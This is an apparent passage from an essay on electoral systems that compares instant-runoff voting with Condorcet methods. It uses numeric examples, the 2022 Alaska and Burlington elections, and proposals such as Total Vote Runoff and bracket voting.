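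A candidate can also appear moderate because voters know little about her. Dennis (2008), in *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet*, imagines a bitter contest between A, with 49% of first choices, and B, with 48%. A third candidate, C, has said nothing controversial and has 3%. Supporters of A and B all rank C second, so C beats A by 51 to 49 and B by 52 to 48. Dennis doubts that C would win a real two-person race, in which voters would learn more about her. That is a fair doubt about what a ranked ballot measures. But if polls showed C winning these comparisons, A and B would have a strong incentive to publicise her record.

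A field of identical candidates at the median would get a perfect score for moderation, even though voters would have no choice of policy. McCune and colleagues add that such convergence could make a Condorcet winner less likely to exist. Without policy differences, voters would have to choose on other grounds, and those preferences need not follow a left–right line.

### Median distance and total distance

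Foley and Maskin concede that a Condorcet method ignores how strongly people feel. A voter who slightly prefers one candidate counts as much as a voter who dreads the other. If we measure strength of feeling by distance, the candidate nearest the median can leave voters worse off on average than another candidate would.

Take five voters at 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, with one candidate at 0.05 and another at 0.4. The median voter is at 0.2.

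| Voter | Distance to the candidate at 0.05 | Distance to the candidate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.90 | 1.65 |

The candidate at 0.05 is nearer the median voter and wins by three votes to two, but the candidate at 0.4 has the smaller total distance to the voters. This can happen only in a lopsided electorate, because in a symmetric one moving a candidate away from the median never reduces the total.

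With two candidates, IRV and a Condorcet method both elect the candidate at 0.05. With three, IRV can elect a less moderate candidate who is closer to the voters on average. Suppose 27% of voters are at 0.1, 24% at 0.4 and 49% at 0.8, with candidates L at 0.1, M at 0.3 and R at 0.55. The median voter is at 0.4. M beats R by 51 to 49 and L by 73 to 27, so M is the Condorcet winner. IRV eliminates M, who has the fewest first-place votes (24%), and elects R. R is farther than M from the median voter (0.15 versus 0.10) but closer to voters on average (0.28 versus 0.32).

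So a study of voter satisfaction and a study of moderation can rank the same two rules differently without either being wrong. But total distance assumes that we can add up different people's dissatisfaction, and it lets a minority outweigh a majority by being far enough away. It also depends heavily on the scale, which is a serious weakness when the positions come from survey answers.

### Winning from last place

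A Condorcet winner may also have trouble being accepted. With three candidates, whenever the two rules disagree, a Condorcet method elects the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. McCune and colleagues warn of a backlash if the public sees this as a victory for the candidate with the fewest votes, and Dennis calls it a political "non-starter". (With more candidates, the Condorcet winner need not be last. In the earlier five-candidate example by Grofman and Feld, the Condorcet winner led the first round and still lost under IRV.)

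*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) offers a principle behind this objection. It distinguishes broad support, which counts every ballot that ranks one candidate above another, from core support, which leaves out voters who prefer some other major candidate to both. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Begich beat Palin by 101,217 to 63,618 counting all ballots. Without the ballots that ranked Peltola first, Palin led by 58,973 to 53,810. The paper defends leaving those ballots out as freedom of association, because Republicans may want to choose between two Republicans without interference from Democrats.

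Hyman and colleagues show that IRV is the only rule that satisfies their core support criterion. But the criterion uses the rule's own final ranking to decide which candidates are major, so it is closer to a restatement of IRV than an independent reason for it. The argument from association suits a party primary better than a general election, whose winner represents everyone. They also have to change the groups to fit the count, appealing to an association of voters who oppose Trump to justify leaving out Palin's supporters.

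There is little direct evidence on how the public would react. FairVote argues that electing Montroll in Burlington, after he came last of the final three with 29%, would have caused far more controversy than electing Kiss did. That may be true, but Burlington repealed IRV after Kiss won from second place, so IRV's results can seem illegitimate too.

In two American experiments, Carey, Helmke and colleagues (2021) found that people considered presidential winners who had lost the popular vote less legitimate. By analogy, voters might reject a Condorcet winner who came last in first choices, or equally an IRV winner who lost a head-to-head comparison, if election officials published it. Their reaction may depend largely on which totals they see on election night.

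Foley and Maskin's ballot of head-to-head contests would change those totals, because there would be no first-place votes to report and the published results would show a Condorcet winner ahead of every opponent. Foley (2023) proposes a smaller change called Total Vote Runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score instead of the one with the fewest first-place votes. In Alaska it would have eliminated Palin, and Begich would then have beaten Peltola.

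In bracket voting, four finalists meet in two semifinals and a final, and ranked ballots decide each match. A Condorcet winner wins every match and therefore the election. Foley expects voters to accept the result because they already accept brackets in basketball.

If there is no Condorcet winner, though, the draw can decide the election. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, z beats x, and all three beat a fourth candidate. Whichever of the three meets the fourth candidate in the semifinal wins the final. Foley considers this fair, since a sports champion doesn't have to beat the loser of the other semifinal. Voters may be less willing to accept this in a Senate election, but cycles are rare enough that it would seldom happen.

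Foley also suggests holding the semifinals in September and the final in November. This would answer Dennis's worry about an unknown candidate, because that candidate would have to win a two-person campaign, but it would require an extra round of voting.
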